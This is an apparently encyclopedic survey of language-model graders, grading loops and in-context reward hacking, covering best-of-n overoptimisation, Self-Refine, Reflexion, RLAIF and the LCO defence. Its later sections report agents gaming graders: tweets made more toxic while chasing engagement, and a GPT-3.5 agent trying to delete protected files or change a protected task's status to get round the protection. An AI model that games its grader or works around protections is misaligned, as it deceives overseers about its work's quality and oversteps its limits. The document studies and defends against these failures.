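# Feedback loops with language-model graders and in-context reward hacking

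## Model graders, feedback loops and reward hacking

A language model can grade written work such as an essay, a program or a reply to a customer. Given the work and a description of what good work looks like, the model returns a score and often a few lines of comment. Developers use these grades to compare systems, to pick the best of several drafts, and to tell a model what to change in its next attempt. The last two uses affect the finished work, so they can lead to reward hacking, in which the score rises because the work comes to fit the grader's mistakes, while the quality of the work stays the same or falls. Researchers call this in-context reward hacking when it happens through text that people or programs feed back to the model, without any change to its weights (the numbers that training sets).

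A *grader* is anything that scores or accepts the work, also called a judge, evaluator or verifier in research papers. A *model grader* is a grader that is itself a language model, usually following a written list of criteria called a rubric. A *fixed check* is a test decided by program code, such as a unit test that runs a function and compares the result with the right answer. The *author model* writes and revises the work. A *grading loop* is a cycle in which a grade or comment on one attempt shapes the next. Researchers disagree about how far to trust these loops. Some find that model grading improves the work, while others find that the work shifts toward whatever the grader rewards. Many would let fixed checks make the final decision, though these checks can also fail.

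### One loop, step by step

Jane Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, built a loop simple enough to serve as a model for the rest. The task was to improve college application essays. The researchers wrote a rubric with four items (grammar and punctuation, development of ideas, vividness of detail, the writer's voice), each scored from 1 to 10, plus an overall score on the same scale. They gave it to two instances of one language model, one acting as grader and the other as author. The loop then ran as follows:

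1. The grader reads the current essay, which at the start is a student's own.
2. It returns scores, remarks on strengths and weaknesses, and suggestions.
3. The author model reads the essay, the scores and the comments, and writes a new version.
4. The new version becomes the current essay, and the cycle starts again.

After five rounds, each essay had six versions, counting the original. Human readers scored the essays against the same rubric, but their scores never entered the loop. When the older model GPT-3.5 filled both roles, the grader's scores rose well above the readers', a gap nobody could have noticed without the human scores.

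### Proxy score and true quality

The number that the loop tries to raise is a *proxy score*: it stands in for what people want. *True quality* is how good the work is by the intended standard. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the two a common notation. Let x be a task and y an output. A policy π is the system's whole way of responding, meaning the probability it gives to each output on each task. R(x, y) is the true reward for an output and R̂(x, y) is the grader's score for it. Averaging over tasks and over the outputs that the policy produces gives

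J(π) = E[R(x, y)] and Ĵ(π) = E[R̂(x, y)],

the expected true reward and the expected proxy reward. Suppose a round of optimisation turns π into π′. The telltale event is

Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π) while J(π′) < J(π).

One sign of reward hacking is that the score rises while the work gets worse. Wahi notes that checking for this pattern misses some cases, because an exploit can be present from the first attempt, or can raise the score without changing the quality. Researchers also can't observe the work's quality, R, directly. They estimate it with expert readers or with a *held-out test*, which the author model never sees, and both methods have errors.

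A grader that is wrong by a constant does no harm to the optimisation. If R̂ = R + c, the grader ranks all outputs as the true standard would, and any change that raises the average of R̂ also raises the average of R. A constant error matters only where the loop compares the score with a pass mark. If the pass mark is 8, a grader that is one point too generous will accept work worth 7. This lowers the effective pass mark, but it never makes the loop prefer a worse draft to a better one. The dangerous errors vary with the output, giving some kinds of answer a bonus and not others.

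*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) used this idea about ranking to give the first formal definition of the problem. Two reward functions are *hackable* if there are any two policies that they rank in opposite orders. The paper's example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally worth cleaning. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic ranks that above cleaning the other two rooms, which is the wrong order. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no such reversal exists among plans that clean a fixed set of rooms, so an incomplete proxy can be unhackable. But once every policy is allowed, including those that act at random, the only unhackable pairs are those that rank all policies in the same order and those in which one reward is constant. Almost any real grader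 is therefore hackable in principle, and what matters in practice is whether a given loop ever reaches the policies on which the rankings disagree.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes the variation in a grader's errors across outputs to compression. A grader reduces many features of an answer, such as truth, tone, safety and relevance, to one number, so quite different answers can get the same score. A valid proof and a fabricated argument might both get full credit, and if the fabricated one is easier to produce, optimizing for the score favors it. Replacing human raters with a model grader moves the score further from what people value, because it then reflects one model's approximation of those values, including that model's blind spots.

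### Weights, selection and text

Wahi's paper compares three ways a score can affect a system. Training can use the score to adjust the model's *weights* so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. In *selection*, the model produces several outputs and the grader picks one. The score can also lead to changes in the *text* that the model reads, such as its standing instructions, worked examples, stored notes or the conversation so far. Selection and changes to the text leave the weights as they are.

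| | Weights | Selection | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the score changes | The model's parameters | Which sample the user receives | Instructions, examples, memory or conversation |
| What remains afterwards | A new version of the model | The grader and the selection rule | A reusable prompt or memory; after a single conversation, only the answer |
| Usual budget | Training data and computing power | Samples per task | Number of edits, length of text |
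| What a reviewer can inspect | Numbers that are hard to interpret | The candidates and the choice among them | The words themselves |
| Main trap | An exploit can persist across many inputs | More samples expose rarer grader errors | A small edit can change behaviour a great deal |

The text column covers both single conversations, where a misleading revision spoils one answer, and systems that save a revised prompt and reuse it, where a flaw spreads to every later task. Engineers can at least read the saved prompt, compare versions and roll it back. Wahi describes a production system in which one prompt change raised the share of outputs whose stated reasons passed a model grader's check from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had adopted the grader's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

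Real systems often combine prompting, selection and training in sequence. A prompt makes an exploit somewhat more common, selection then favours it, and if developers later train on the selected outputs, the exploit ends up in the weights. A safeguard applied only to training can miss the effects of prompting and selection.

### How selection finds a rare error

Selection is the easiest of the three to analyse because its probabilities can be calculated exactly. In *best-of-n* sampling, a model produces n independent outputs and the system returns the one with the highest score. Suppose that 1% of a model's outputs are an exploit, and that the grader ranks the exploit above everything else. The system then returns the exploit whenever it appears in at least one of the n samples, which has probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is 1% with one sample, about 15% with 16 and about 63% with 100. The probability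 rises even though the model has not changed and nobody has searched for the exploit. A grader that errs on one ordinary output in a hundred would also look quite good in a spot check.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares choosing the top-scoring sample out of many to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the top-scoring sample tends to be one that the grader overrated.

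How far can best-of-n move a model's behaviour overall? The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they part. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the divergence between the best-of-n policy and the original model is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n,

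with natural logarithms. The bound is 0 for one sample, about 1.84 for 16 and about 3.62 for 100. Earlier papers had treated the formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues refute that with a model that has only two equally likely outputs: its divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. For long texts, where any single output is very improbable, the formula is close to the truth as long as n is not too large.

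Although the bound grows slowly, it offers little protection against a concentrated error. In the example above, the exploit went from 1% to 63% of outputs within a divergence of 3.62. Wahi derives a more direct guarantee. If the grader's error always lies within a range of width M, a divergence of D can change the average overestimate by at most M√(D/2). With the best-of-n bound at 16 samples, this limit is 0.96M, barely below the M that the change could never exceed anyway. Divergence also doesn't measure whether a policy has moved toward or away from the outputs the grader overrates. Wahi constructs a case with three equally likely outputs, one of which the grader overrates. A policy that moves far from the starting point (divergence 0.280) puts less weight on the overrated output, while one that barely moves (0.013) puts more.

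Text lacks even this kind of bound. Capping a prompt's length or the number of edits limits how much a reviewer has to read, but not how much the model's behaviour changes.

### The shape of the curve

People often picture reward hacking as a curve in which true quality rises, peaks and then falls while the proxy score keeps climbing. A small example from Wahi shows where the shape comes from. A model has five possible outputs:

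| Output | Share of samples | True quality | Grader's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The grader scores the common outputs almost correctly but is badly wrong about the two rare ones, d and e. With one sample, the average true quality is 0.31. It peaks at 0.68 with eight samples, because selection then rarely picks a and usually picks c. With 100 samples, selection usually picks d or e, and quality falls to 0.29, slightly below its one-sample value. Meanwhile, the average score rises from 0.30 with one sample to 0.78 with eight and 0.95 with 100. As the number of samples grows further, quality approaches 0.10.

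Khalaf and colleagues list four shapes that such a curve can take as optimisation gets stronger: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall (reward hacking), a fall followed by a rise (which they call reward grokking), and immediate decline. They tie the shape to how scores relate to quality at the two ends of the grader's ranking. If higher scores mean better work among the low-scoring outputs but worse work among the top-scoring ones, the curve rises and then falls. The reverse pattern makes it fall and then rise.

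The two-ends rule is a useful guide, but the share of outputs affected by the error also matters. Wahi's second grader gives its highest mark to output a, which is worthless and makes up half of all samples. The grader ranks the other four outputs correctly, so the rule would predict that average quality rises at first, but it falls from 0.31 to 0.18 with the second sample. Khalaf and colleagues' claim that any bounded measure of true quality has at most one turning point is also too broad. If a ranking runs from bad work to good work and back to bad, then ends in an excellent one-in-a-million output, average quality will rise, fall and eventually rise again.

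The rise and fall also occurs outside toy examples. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports it for best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with several reward models scoring the answers.

### Earlier work on overoptimisation

The general idea is older than language models. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) listed both Goodhart's law and feedback loops among the sources of reward hacking. Its example of a feedback loop was an advertising system that uses clicks to find the most useful advertisements and ends up amplifying its own earlier choices.

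Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They worked with reward models, which are language models trained on choices between pairs of answers to output a single number. Because human labels are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then optimised against the smaller models by reinforcement learning, which changes the weights, and by best-of-n. Under both methods the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n, the gain in gold score followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β depend on the reward model. They chose this formula using up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

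They also worked out that if a grader's error were random noise unrelated to quality, then under standard assumptions about the noise, true quality would still rise, but more slowly than the score. A fall in true quality therefore points to something worse, such as systematic errors among the highest-scoring outputs.

More training data for the grader increases the achievable gain in true reward, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that this gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of training comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. When data are the bottleneck, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power. Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons.

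These results all concern trained reward models that return only a number. A model grader working from a rubric also returns comments, which the author model can act on directly, so the same formulas may not hold in a grading loop.

### Two meanings of in-context reward hacking

Two 2024 papers introduced the term in-context reward hacking with different meanings. Alexander Pan, Jones, Jagadeesan and Steinhardt, in *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, used it for the harmful side effects that arise when a model pursues a goal through repeated feedback from the world, as when tweets revised for engagement also become more toxic. They distinguished *output-refinement*, in which the model uses feedback to revise earlier outputs, from *policy-refinement*, in which it changes how it acts, for instance after an error message. Jane Pan and colleagues used the term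 for a divergence between a grader's score and human judgement of the same goal. In their study, the two diverged even though the human readers and the model grader had the same rubric. Later writers often merge the two meanings; *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, cites both papers under the one name.

Both cases fit the notation above if true quality includes everything people care about. In the first, the proxy leaves something out, like the cleaning robot's missing rooms. In the second, the proxy covers the right thing but measures it inaccurately. The remedies differ. Measuring engagement more accurately would not make the tweets less toxic, because engagement really did go up; someone has to add low toxicity to the goal. In the essay case, the goal was already written down, but the grader applied it incorrectly.

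## The case for letting a model grade the work

A program can test whether a function returns the right number, but it can't test in the same way whether a summary is clear, a web page is attractive or a research plan is worth following. People can judge these things, but their work is slow and expensive. According to The RLHF Book, an online textbook by one of the developers of the open Tülu 3 models, a fairly small contract for human preference data (judgements about which of two answers is better) costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks. Buyers expect to throw out a good part of the early batches, and they have to book weeks ahead for subjects in high demand, such as mathematics and coding.

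A language model can grade work in seconds and also explain what to fix. The explanation matters most when the grade feeds into another attempt, because a low score shows only that something is wrong. If the grader comments that a loop is slow and that the formula n(n+1)/2 would give the same sum, the author model can replace the loop with the formula.

Supporters of model grading can accept an imperfect grader as long as it agrees with people often enough that acting on its grades improves the work, and they have experiments in which this happened.

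### Revising work with written feedback

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, used a single model as author and grader, with no retraining:

1. The model writes a first output.
2. A second prompt asks the same model for feedback. Examples in the prompt show comments that point to a particular phrase or line and name a change to make.
3. A third prompt supplies the task with all earlier drafts and comments, and asks for a new version.
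4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the feedback signals a stop, or for at most four rounds.

They ran the loop on seven tasks with three OpenAI models and found an average gain of about 20 percentage points. The results for GPT-4 were:

| Task | GPT-4 alone | With Self-Refine | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replying in a dialogue | 25.4 | 74.6 | Preference between the two outputs |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 3.8 | 36.2 | Preference |
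| Inventing acronyms | 30.4 | 56.0 | Preference |
| Making code readable | 27.4 | 56.2 | Share of variables that GPT-4 judged well named |
| Writing a text around 20–30 given concepts | 15.0 | 45.0 | Share of concepts covered |
| Speeding up code | 27.3 | 36.0 | Share of programs optimised |
| School mathematics | 92.9 | 93.1 | Share solved |

For the preference tasks, people compared a subset of the outputs without knowing which were refined, and GPT-4 acted as a proxy for human judges. Its choices correlated with theirs at 82% for sentiment, 71% for dialogue and 68% for acronyms. Some of the largest gains were therefore measured partly by a model, though the human comparisons also favoured the refined versions.

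The content of the feedback mattered. On sentiment reversal, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific comments, 31.2 with generic ones and 0 with none. The benefit also didn't come just from producing more text, since people preferred the refined output to all four independent first drafts. Madaan and colleagues read through failed cases in code and mathematics and traced 94% of them to feedback that misplaced the error or proposed the wrong fix. In the other 6%, the model misapplied good feedback.

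Self-Refine is an output-refinement loop. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes a policy-refinement loop for agents. An actor tries the task and an evaluator scores the attempt. A third component, also a language model, reads the attempt and its score and writes a short account of what went wrong. The system stores up to three of these accounts, and the actor reads them before trying again. In one simulated household, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up the mug, then looked for the lamp at the wrong desk. In its reflection, the agent wrote that it should go to desk 1 and find the lamp first, and its second attempt succeeded.

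With this loop, an agent completed 130 of 134 household tasks over 12 trials, 22 percentage points above the baseline. Accuracy rose by 20 points on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. On HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, accuracy reached 91%, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone.

These results provide less evidence about model graders than they seem to, because the evaluator was often a fixed check. For HotpotQA, it compared the agent's answer with the correct one. For the 130 household tasks, a hand-written rule flagged repeated actions and attempts longer than 30 steps. For programming, the model wrote up to six unit tests and the system ran them, so the verdict depended on how the code behaved on tests the model had chosen.

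An experiment on 50 hard Rust programming problems separates the effects of tests and written reflection. GPT-4 alone solved 60%, and the full loop solved 68%. With tests but no reflection, the figure stayed at 60%, which supports the claim that explanations help beyond a bare verdict. With reflection but no tests, it fell to 52%, because the model couldn't detect when its program was already right and kept making harmful edits. Poor tests also lowered the score. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, the loop scored 77.1%, compared with 80.1% for GPT-4 alone. There, 16.3% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

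Both designs remain in use. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) lists Self-Refine as a method for spending more computation on an answer. The household agents in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) use the Reflexion loop, again with a memory of three reflections.

### The objection from reasoning tasks

If a model can correct its answer, why doesn't it give the correct answer in the first place? Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, started from this question. Their paper, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2024, tested what they call intrinsic self-correction: the model answers, reviews its own answer and answers again, with no outside information. They used GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The percentages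 of correct answers were:

| Model | Test | First answer | After one review | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| Llama 2 | GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

Some of these drops are small. GPT-4 Turbo answered 200 questions per test, so its final loss on GSM8K was three answers. But no model improved, and GPT-3.5 lost 34 points on the full set of 1,221 CommonSenseQA questions. Huang and colleagues attribute the losses to the models' inability to judge whether their reasoning was correct. The wrong options in CommonSenseQA often look relevant, so asking a model to reconsider can make it switch from the right option to a wrong one.

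Some earlier papers, including Reflexion, reported gains because their loops checked each answer against the correct one to decide when to stop. Such a loop never revises an answer that is already right, so its accuracy cannot fall. GPT-3.5's score on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3% with this stopping rule and fell without it.

Huang and colleagues also found a problem with the Self-Refine task in which a model writes text using a list of concepts. The feedback prompt clearly asked for every concept, but the first prompt did not. After they added that instruction to the first prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of the concepts on its first try, compared with the 67.0% that Madaan and colleagues had reported after refinement. Applying Self-Refine to these better drafts lowered coverage to 75.1%. A fair test of a grading loop has to include the grader's instructions in the first prompt.

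A method that uses extra computation should also be compared with other ways of using that computation. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. With nine responses per question, debate reached 83.0% on GSM8K, while a majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

Supporters can accept most of this. Madaan and colleagues had themselves found almost no gain in mathematics, where ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. When an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong, the gain exceeded five points. Huang and colleagues limit their conclusion to reasoning, and they grant that self-correction may work for style or safety, since a model can often recognise an inappropriate response even where it misses a flaw in an argument. They also recommend feedback from running code, search engines and trained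 verifiers. The remaining dispute is over which kinds of work a model can grade well enough for a loop to help. Grading work in smaller parts might add to them. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), the model judges a mathematical solution one step at a time, because earlier methods that rewarded whole answers had done poorly in mathematics.

The models have also changed since Huang and colleagues tested systems from 2023. Developers have since used reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check to train reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. According to the RLHF Book, this training raises scores across a range of reasoning tests. The 2023 figures are therefore a poor guide to how often a current model would change a correct answer to a wrong one. Much of the improvement came from fixed checks during training,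 though, so supporters can't credit all of it to model grading. The benefit of those checks fits Huang and colleagues' advice to use outside feedback.

### Model grades as a training signal

Two papers at the 2024 ICML conference tested model grades on the softer qualities that Huang and colleagues had set aside, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Both used the grades to change a model's weights. The established method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a language model to score well with a reward model built from people's comparisons. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) has a language model make the comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes this as replacing

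P_human(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) with P_AI(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x),

where each term is the probability that the judge prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ on task x. The method works to the extent that the second probability tracks the first.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared the two directly. They trained versions of a small PaLM 2 model, a Google language model, on human comparisons and on comparisons by the largest PaLM 2. The grader saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the results, because models tend to favour an answer for its position. People then judged the trained models:

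| | Trained on human feedback | Trained on model feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Replies rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

The differences in the first two rows are not statistically significant, and in direct comparisons people had no clear preference between the two trained models. These results are good evidence for model grading because people judged the final answers. Both trained models wrote longer answers than the starting model, which could have swayed the judges, but both still beat it after a correction for length. Lee and colleagues estimate that the model's labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

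The grader didn't have to be very accurate. On summaries, the large PaLM 2 matched human preferences 78% of the time at best. Lee and colleagues compared this with an earlier estimate that human raters agree with one another 73–77% of the time, but the comparison favors the model, which they tested only on pairs where the human rater had been confident. The smallest PaLM 2 matched human preferences only 62.7% of the time, yet people preferred the summaries of a model trained on its choices to the starting model's 68% of the time. In another version, the small model scored each answer from 1 to 10 during training, with no separate reward model. People preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 74% of the time, and the helpful replies 66% of the time. For the helpful replies, the grader was identical to the starting model, so the gain could not have come from a stronger model's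 judgments.

In RLAIF the grader normally stays fixed. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used the same model to write and grade answers, so the grader changed as the model was trained. They first trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of grading. The model then wrote four answers to each of a set of new prompts and scored them out of five for qualities such as relevance and clarity, averaging three scores per answer. Training on pairs of the best and worst answers to each prompt made the model more likely to produce answers like the best ones. The new model then wrote and graded the data used to train the next.

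On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the win rate rose from 9.94% for the first model to 15.38% for the second and 20.44% for the third. GPT-4 judged the answers, and the two models might share preferences that people don't, so these figures can't establish whether model grades are trustworthy. There is less evidence from people, but when the authors compared answers to 50 instructions without knowing which model had written them, their preferences followed the same trend. The model also became a slightly better grader, agreeing with human rankings on 81.7% of held-out pairs, up from 78.7%.

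Other measurements are less encouraging. The average answer more than doubled in length from the first model to the third, and model graders tend to reward length. Accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% on GSM8K and from 35.5% to 31.9% on a test of factual questions. Yuan and colleagues had not expected gains on either test, because their training prompts were mostly unrelated to those skills. They ran only three rounds and left open whether reward hacking can occur in their system.

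The RLHF Book describes how industry has since divided the work between models and people. Models have largely taken over writing example answers for training. In academic studies, preference data from models performs about as well as human data, but the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Models now do much of the scoring in evaluations, while people still supply the benchmarks and the correct answers.

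### Model graders in current products

Developers have also used rubric-based rewards to extend model grading to work that lacks a single correct answer. A model can write a weighted rubric for each prompt, and a grader's scores against that rubric serve as the training reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an edition of the same textbook, presents this as a way to bring reinforcement learning to domains without verifiable answers. Early applications include following instructions and writing research reports.

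Model graders also guide agents while they work. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* describes a command in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, that lets the user set a completion condition, such as "all tests in test/auth pass". After each turn, a small second model decides whether the agent has met the condition, has not met it yet or cannot meet it. If the agent has not met it yet, it continues with the grader's reason as guidance. The grader reads only the conversation and runs nothing itself, so Anthropic advises users to name a measurable end state and a way for the agent to prove it. VentureBeat reports that LangChain, Google and OpenAI also offer ways to stop agents from finishing too early.

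In March 2026, Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic described a more elaborate system in which one agent built web pages and another opened them in a browser, clicked through them and wrote a critique. The grader judged each page on coherence of design, originality, technical craft and ease of use, rather than on whether it was beautiful. Each page went through 5 to 15 rounds. Scores generally rose, though Rajasekaran regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. Even the first versions, made before the grader had commented, were better than those made without the criteria. Some of the benefit therefore came from telling the building agent what good work looks like, which fits Huang and colleagues' point about prompts.

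For whole applications, Rajasekaran added a planning agent and had the grader test each feature. When asked for a tool to make retro video games, a single agent built one whose games didn't respond to the controls. The full system's games were playable, but it cost more than 20 times as much to run. This was one person's assessment of one product. In early runs, the grader found real faults, then dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. Over several rounds, Rajasekaran read its logs for judgements he disagreed with and rewrote its instructions until its grading seemed reasonable.

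These runs used Claude Opus 4.5. With its successor, Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran cut the grading to a single pass at the end, because the new model could do many of the tasks reliably alone and checking them wasted money. The grader still helped with the parts at the edge of the model's ability, though a grader built on the same model is also most likely to be wrong there.

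## The case that a loop ends up serving its grader

A grader can agree with people most of the time and still steer a loop badly if its errors consistently favour one kind of work. Averaging many grades largely cancels random errors but not this bias, and a loop that keeps whatever scores well will keep more and more of the favoured work. Critics of model grading conclude that, after enough rounds, the work suits the grader better than it suits the task.

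### How errors accumulate

Write a draft's score as s = q + e, where q is its true quality and e is the grader's error. A revision changes the score by

Δs = Δq + Δe,

and the loop keeps the revision if Δs is positive. Suppose half of all revisions improve the draft by one point and half make it one point worse, while the error independently moves up or down by half a point. The loop then keeps exactly the real improvements. If the error moves by two points instead, the loop keeps every revision the grader overrates, good or bad, and on average quality doesn't change. A loop can drift from the first situation into the second without any change in the grader. Large improvements tend to come early, and once they run out, the grader's errors can exceed the remaining differences in quality.

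The errors in this example are still random. Now suppose the grader adds two points whenever a revision adds technical vocabulary, and each addition makes the text half a point worse. Each such revision raises the score by 1.5 points, so the loop accepts it. After four rounds, the score has risen by six points and quality has fallen by two. Grading each draft ten times and averaging the results wouldn't remove the bonus, because every grade includes it.

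Real graders can err in a consistent direction. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) reports several months of running loops in which language models rewrote prompts, mostly for reviewing contracts. One grader, which scored code from 1 to 5, was too generous towards code that looked tidy. It gave 4 for robustness to a service with a memory leak that would eventually crash it, while a human expert gave the same code 1. It also gave 4 to a library that contained live passwords and silently discarded every error, and described the error handling as defensive. These are selected examples, but they suggest that the grader can detect a feature and misjudge its value, which an instruction to read more carefully wouldn't fix.

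In another of Wahi's cases, a loop turned one wrong mark into lasting damage. A fault in the software that prepared the reference answers labelled a contract as compliant when it lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the omission, but the grader followed the faulty label and marked the report wrong. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt, so a fault that would have lost the agent one mark in a one-off evaluation removed correct rules from every later review. Because the original mistake was in the data, the case demonstrates amplification but provides little evidence about the judgement of model graders.

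Not every loop has a step that accepts or rejects revisions. In the essay experiment, each new version replaced the last, and the grader's bias could enter through its comments. Some loops have no grade, and the author model relies on its own idea of what will succeed, as in the experiment that introduced the term "in-context reward hacking."

### Toxic tweets and protected files

Alexander Pan, Jones, Jagadeesan and Steinhardt presented that experiment at ICML 2024. *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a GPT-4 agent revising tweets to increase engagement also made them more toxic, and that a GPT-3.5 agent tried to delete protected files to finish its task. The first is an example of output-refinement and the second of policy-refinement.

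Wan and colleagues give the idea a formal definition. Let u be the user's instruction and τ_t the record of everything the agent has done and observed up to step t. R_h is how helpful a person would judge that record to be, and R_s is how safe. In-context reward hacking has occurred if

R_h(u, τ_t) > R_h(u, τ_1) and R_s(u, τ_t) < R_s(u, τ_1).

Under this definition, the agent has become more helpful but less safe than it was at the first step. The earlier test instead looks for a mistaken score that rises while true quality falls. Here, helpfulness and safety both matter to people and both can be measured correctly, so the definition also covers an agent that gives up safety to make real progress on its task.

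### A rerun on four models

Wan and colleagues repeated both kinds of experiment. For the tweets, they used the topics from the 2024 paper. They repeatedly gave the model its previous tweet and told it to make the tweet more engaging. Google's Perspective API, an automatic classifier, scored each tweet for toxicity. Without a defence, toxicity grew in 54.5% of the runs for GPT-3.5, 76.0% for GPT-4, 68.8% for Qwen2.5-72B and 85.0% for Llama-3.1-405B.

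The percentages are less dramatic than they look, because a run counts as growing if it shows any upward trend. The researchers compared every pair of tweets in a run and counted the run as growing if the later tweet was more toxic in more than half of the pairs. Scores that changed at random would pass this test about half the time, so GPT-3.5's 54.5% is close to chance. The researchers also tested the average trend, which was upward for all four models, with p-values from 0.004 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.000002 for GPT-4. The effect is clear for the other three models and modest for GPT-3.5.

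The policy-refinement tasks came from ToolEmu, a collection of scenarios in which agents use simulated tools and could leak private data, lose money or damage files. GPT-4 read the record of each attempt and classified whether the agent had pursued its goal unsafely. It flagged 31.7% of attempts by GPT-3.5, 22.2% by GPT-4, 21.5% by Qwen and 33.1% by Llama.

In one case, the user asked the agent to delete every task with "Test" in its title from a to-do list. One task was protected, so the agent tried to change its status to get around the protection, and the system refused. Wan and colleagues count this as hacking because the agent attempted it, even though no harm followed. Counting attempts is a reasonable way to study an agent's tendencies, but the resulting rates overstate how often anything went wrong. GPT-4 also had instructions to look for "overly literal" and "shortcut-seeking" behaviour,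 which could include conduct that many people would find merely clumsy.

Neither measurement quite tests the definition. The toxicity figure doesn't show whether engagement rose in the same run. The unsafe-action figure doesn't compare the end of an attempt with its beginning, so it would include an agent that acted unsafely at its first step, before receiving any feedback.

In a smaller experiment that bears on this gap, Wan and colleagues limited how many error messages the simulated tools could return, since the 2024 paper had linked hacking to unusual feedback. GPT-3.5 behaved unsafely in 10% of attempts with no errors, 14% with at most one, 32% with at most two, and 8% with at most three. They suggest that the rate fell at the highest limit because the agent gave up early. GPT-4's rates at the same limits were 10%, 8%, 4% and 6%, so errors didn't make it less safe. Judging by the percentages,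 each setting had about 50 attempts, too few for small differences to be reliable. Still, some of the unsafe behaviour evidently doesn't require error feedback, and only GPT-3.5 showed the expected rise.

### A defence that uses a grader

Wan and colleagues also built a defence, LLM-based Constraint Optimization (LCO), which works without retraining:

1. Before the task starts, the model lists specific safety limits, such as leaving protected files alone, and the system adds them to the instruction.
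2. The model produces five candidate tweets or actions.
3. A grader scores their safety. For tweets this is the Perspective API, and for actions it is the language model GPT-4o.
4. The model combines high-scoring candidates into new ones and rewrites low-scoring ones.
5. GPT-4o picks the final output from the enlarged pool. For actions, it can also reject every candidate, which halts the task.

They compared it with two simpler defences. In Self-Defense, the model checks each output and tries again if it finds the output unsafe. Goal Priority adds a general instruction to put safety above usefulness.

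| | No defence | Self-Defense | Goal Priority | LCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tweet runs with growing toxicity** | | | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.5% | 58.8% | 42.1% | 46.2% |
| GPT-4 | 76.0% | 74.5% | 70.0% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68.8% | 60.0% | 35.0% | 42.9% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 85.0% | 57.9% | 70.0% | 52.6% |
| **Tool tasks with unsafe behaviour** | | | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 31.7% | 9.9% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
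| GPT-4 | 22.2% | 7.0% | 16.2% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 21.5% | 16.7% | 17.4% | 4.2% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 33.1% | 9.8% | 14.6% | 6.3% |

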